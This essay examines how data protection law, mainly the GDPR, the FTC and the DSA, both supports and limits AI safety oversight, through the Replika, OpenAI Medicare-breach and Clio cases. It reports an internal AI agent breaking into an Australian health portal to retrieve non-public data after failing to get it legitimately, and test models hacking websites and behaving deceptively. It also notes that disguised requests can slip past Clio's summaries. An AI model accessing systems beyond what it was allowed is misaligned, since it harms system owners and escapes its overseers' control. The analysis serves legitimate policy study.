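Data protection law would matter for AI safety even if it had no effect on the number of developers. It gives regulators powers they can use against a dangerous product, but it also limits the records that help a developer or investigator find out what went wrong.

### Data protection authorities as safety supervisors

Europe's data protection authorities had strong powers over AI companies years before the AI Act existed. Under the GDPR they can demand information, enter a company's premises, examine its equipment and order changes. They can also ban a company from processing personal data, temporarily or permanently. A chatbot can't reply to people without processing what they type, so in practice such a ban shuts the service down in the authority's country. These powers apply to small start-ups as well as frontier developers.

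The GDPR also requires a company to write an impact assessment before it starts a high-risk project. The assessment must describe how the company will use personal data, why it needs to, what could happen to the people concerned and how it will protect them. If the risk remains high despite those protections, the company must consult the regulator, which normally has eight weeks to give advice. But the company writes the assessment itself and doesn't have to publish it, and the regulator may never see it without asking for it.

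Data protection rules are limited as a safety tool mainly because they cover only dangers that involve the use of personal data. A data protection authority can step in when a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, because the chatbot is processing that teenager's messages. But a model that helps someone design a pathogen may not break any data protection rule.

### The companion chatbot Replika

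Italy's Garante used these powers to protect children from Replika, an app that lets people create a virtual friend, therapist or romantic partner. On 2 February 2023, after reading press reports and making its own checks, it ordered the app's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data. Luka blocked the app and its website in Italy.

According to the Garante's final decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), Replika was meant for adults but asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. It did not block people who said they were children, and its replies to them could be sexually explicit.

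In June 2023 the Garante agreed to let Replika return if Luka met six conditions. Luka had to ask for a date of birth and stop rejected users from immediately entering a different one. It also had to plan how to keep children out, possibly by analysing what users wrote, and how to let users flag inappropriate replies. In July Luka told the Garante it had complied.

The inquiry also obtained information that regulators seldom get from a small developer. Luka explained that it improved its model using short extracts from users' chats and their reactions to replies, and that its filters looked for words and patterns linked to self-harm and murder. It also handed over its impact assessment, but the document was undated and unsigned, which makes it poor evidence that Luka considered the risks before launch. The Garante concluded that Luka had not assessed the risks to children in advance.

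The Garante reasoned indirectly, because the GDPR does not require chatbots to be safe to talk to. It argued that a service for adults did not need children's data, so collecting it broke the data minimisation rule. It also found that Luka had failed to build safeguards into the product. This reasoning helps keep children off Replika, but does little for adults whom Replika harms.

The results were mixed. In 2025, more than two years after the block, the Garante found that a child could register with a false date of birth and then correct it without losing access. A rejected user could avoid the 24-hour wait by opening a private browsing window and entering a new email address, even an invented one. The Garante could see that users were able to flag replies, but it could not see what Luka did with the flags. It ordered more changes within 30 days and then opened a second inquiry into how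 Luka had assessed risks while developing and training the model.

The Replika case also shows that a privacy regulator may want a company to monitor its users more closely. Luka can spot children from what they write only by analysing users' conversations, including those of adults.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR. The closest it has to a national privacy regulator is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2021 the FTC used this power to make the photo app company Everalbum delete AI models it had developed with users' photos, and in 2023 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance.

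On 14 October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, after several incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in tests. Each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies that it did not name.

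The combination makes sense because the same documents can show whether a company kept its promises on both privacy and safety. But a deception case depends on what the company told its customers. The more detailed a developer's published safety commitments are, the more the FTC can check, so companies may promise less. The FTC can also call a practice unfair without pointing to a broken promise, but it must then show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that wider benefits do not outweigh. That is difficult to show for a near miss.

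Political influence is another concern, because the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force. Anthropic had warned investors to expect more than its share of government scrutiny, and the focus on the company appears to bear this out, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The FTC demanded the testimony on the day Anthropic was presenting its share offering to investors. The company said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The GDPR at least requires governments to leave data protection authorities independent.

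### The breach of the Medicare portal

Breach notification should tell authorities about incidents they would not discover themselves. Its first big test with a chatbot was inconclusive. The Garante learned from the press about the fault that exposed ChatGPT users' conversation titles in March 2023, and later accused OpenAI of failing to report it. The Tribunale di Roma annulled the Garante's decision on jurisdictional grounds, without ruling on whether OpenAI had failed to report the fault. The Garante has since taken the decision offline, according to the notice that replaced its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

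A more serious incident took place in June 2026. OpenAI had asked an internal AI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

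| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
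| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials have been told | 92 |

OpenAI emailed an inbox for tips from the public and described the problem as a "security vulnerability". Australia's prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to members of parliament (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

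Data protection law probably did not require OpenAI to report anything. Australia's Privacy Act requires an organisation to notify the regulator and the people affected if someone gains unauthorised access to personal information it holds and serious harm is likely. Here, that duty would have fallen on the agency that was broken into, which did not know about the break-in. OpenAI also told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information. The GDPR would have left the same gap, because it too puts the duty on the organisation whose data is exposed.

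Newer AI laws might not have helped. California's frontier model law, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. But it defines such incidents mainly by death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe, so reading files on a statistics server may not qualify.

If OpenAI had been under a duty like the GDPR's to report within 72 hours of learning of the incident, it would have had to tell the Australians by 15 August at the latest, 26 days earlier than it did. The other 54 days of the delay passed before OpenAI had recorded the incident. A reporting deadline can't shorten that part unless companies also have to check their agents' logs promptly.

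Governments have started to address this gap with measures outside privacy law. According to Curi, the Super Intelligence Force announced in October 2026 that all AI companies must report and fix incidents immediately. Australia plans AI safety legislation for 2027. In Europe, the Council's plan to limit breach reports to high-risk cases would give regulators less information about smaller failures, which can be early signs of larger ones.

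### Which records may a developer keep?

Investigators need records, but the GDPR requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. It sets no fixed time limit, and preventing abuse can justify keeping some data for longer. Under its consumer policy, for example, Anthropic normally removes a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it. However, it may keep a chat for up to two years if its systems flag it as breaking the rules, and may keep the scores from its automatic safety checks for up to seven years.

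This works only if the company recognises a dangerous chat at the time. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and it might have missed the breach if it had kept those logs for only 30 days. Privacy law was unlikely to force their deletion, because internal test runs need not contain much personal data. Privacy and oversight conflict more over customers' agents, whose logs can include private emails, medical appointments and the names of colleagues.

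A copyright case brought the same conflict into court. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles. In May 2025 a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise have deleted, even if the user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. The Times and other publishers feared that people who used ChatGPT to get round paywalls would be especially likely to delete their chats. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users and conflicted with privacy laws, but a second judge upheld the order.

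OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. The court later made OpenAI hand over a sample of 20 million chats, with identifying details removed, from the tens of billions it had kept anyway.

The publishers' argument applies at least as well to safety, because someone planning a crime has a strong reason to delete the evidence. But for more than four months the order also preserved the deleted chats of an enormous number of people unconnected to the case. A safety investigator could ask for something narrower, such as a freeze on the records of particular accounts or of everyone who used a certain feature on a certain day. The investigator would still need to learn of the incident before the records were due to be deleted.

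The AI Act doesn't fully resolve the conflict. As adopted in 2024, it requires companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, for at least six months. The minimum doesn't apply where other rules differ, and the Act specifically mentions data protection law.

### Testing for bias

Minimisation can also hide unfair treatment. Suppose an AI system for recruiters wrongly rejects 200 of 1,000 qualified applicants, an overall error rate of 20%. It might have rejected 120 of 800 applicants from the ethnic majority (15%) and 80 of 200 from a minority (40%). Nobody can calculate those two rates without knowing or estimating the applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR generally prohibits companies from using.

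In *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence* (2023), Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that in many circumstances the GDPR prevents companies from using data such as people's ethnicity or religion to test AI for bias. They also weighed the case against an exception, since a company that stores this data could lose it in a breach or use it for something else.

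The AI Act, as adopted, created a limited exception that lets the provider of a high-risk system use sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, record why it needed the data, and delete the data after correcting the bias.

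Two of the exception's limits matter for oversight. It covered only high-risk systems, which left out most general chatbots, although the Commission proposed in 2025 to extend it to other systems and models. The provider also must not give other parties access to the data, so an outside auditor who wants to repeat the test may have to work inside the company or rely on its results.

### Data for outside researchers

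Companies sometimes cite privacy to block researchers whose work might embarrass them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising, and said its privacy settlement with the FTC required this. An FTC official replied that this was inaccurate, because the settlement did not rule out exceptions for good-faith research.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, takes most of this decision away from the company. Researchers who want to study risks to society from a very large platform or search engine apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect personal data. If the regulator approves, the platform must supply the data, though it can ask the regulator to change the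 request if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets.

The procedure for non-public data has been open since 29 October 2025. A separate part of the article gives researchers easier access to data that is already public. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access.

Article 40 shows that a law can protect personal data and still open a company to scrutiny. But its value for AI safety is limited because it covers an AI service only if the Commission has designated it as a very large platform or search engine, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It does not cover a small companion app or an internal agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal.

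### Summaries instead of chats

Developers can also learn how people use their models without having staff read individual chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Anthropic's system for this in *Clio*. It works in five steps:

1. A Claude model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries together.
3. A model reads some of the summaries in each group and writes a title and description for it.
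4. The system removes groups with too few users or conversations, and a model checks the rest for private details.
5. The system arranges the groups by topic, so that staff can look through them.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. They then applied it to a million real chats with Claude. Developing web and mobile apps accounted for more than 10% of them, education for more than 7% and business strategy for nearly 6%.

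Clio also uncovered misuse that was hard to see in any single chat, such as a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. It also helped Anthropic check its other safety filters. Some had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with job applications, and some had missed harmful requests that involved translation.

The minimum group size that protects privacy also creates Clio's main blind spot. Suppose five people have 20 chats about making a toxin, among a million others. Clio might delete this small group or merge it with thousands of ordinary chemistry questions, under a description that mentions only homework. Lowering the minimum would reveal more rare dangers but also make individuals easier to recognise. Anthropic therefore needs other filters that check each chat separately. For safety investigations, it also runs a version of Clio that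 keeps the link to users' accounts, which only a few authorised staff may see.

The summaries can be wrong too, and someone who knows how the system works could disguise a harmful request as an ordinary one. Clio also can't replace the original records, because an old summary may not answer a question that investigators think of after the chats are gone. Anthropic still needs a legal basis for the analysis under the GDPR, because a model processes the chats even though no employee reads them.

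The greatest weakness for outsiders is that Anthropic runs the system itself and chooses what to publish. A regulator could require several developers to produce the same kind of summaries and check a random sample against the original chats. The regulator would then have comparable figures without a copy of everyone's conversations.

### Are the direct effects better evidenced?

The direct benefits are easier to establish than any effect through market structure. The Garante's order against Replika led directly to a block and then to age checks. There is no comparable evidence that privacy law makes the race between frontier developers safer or more dangerous. That argument would hold only if the law changes which companies reach the frontier, which no study has measured, and if the theoretical models correctly describe how those companies behave.

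However, the Replika record documents Luka's changes but not how many children they protected. A difference-in-differences study comparing child users in Italy with those in a similar country without a block could help estimate that number. Even a clear result would provide little evidence about the most capable models, whose worst risks need not involve personal data.

The ways data protection rules directly hinder safety oversight are less well documented than the ways they help it. The rules on deletion and sensitive data restrict what developers can keep and test, but the log dispute concerned copyright, and the delay over Medicare had other causes. Stronger evidence would be an investigation that failed because privacy law had made a company delete the logs. Such cases may have gone unnoticed, since the deleted logs would often have been the only evidence that something had happened.
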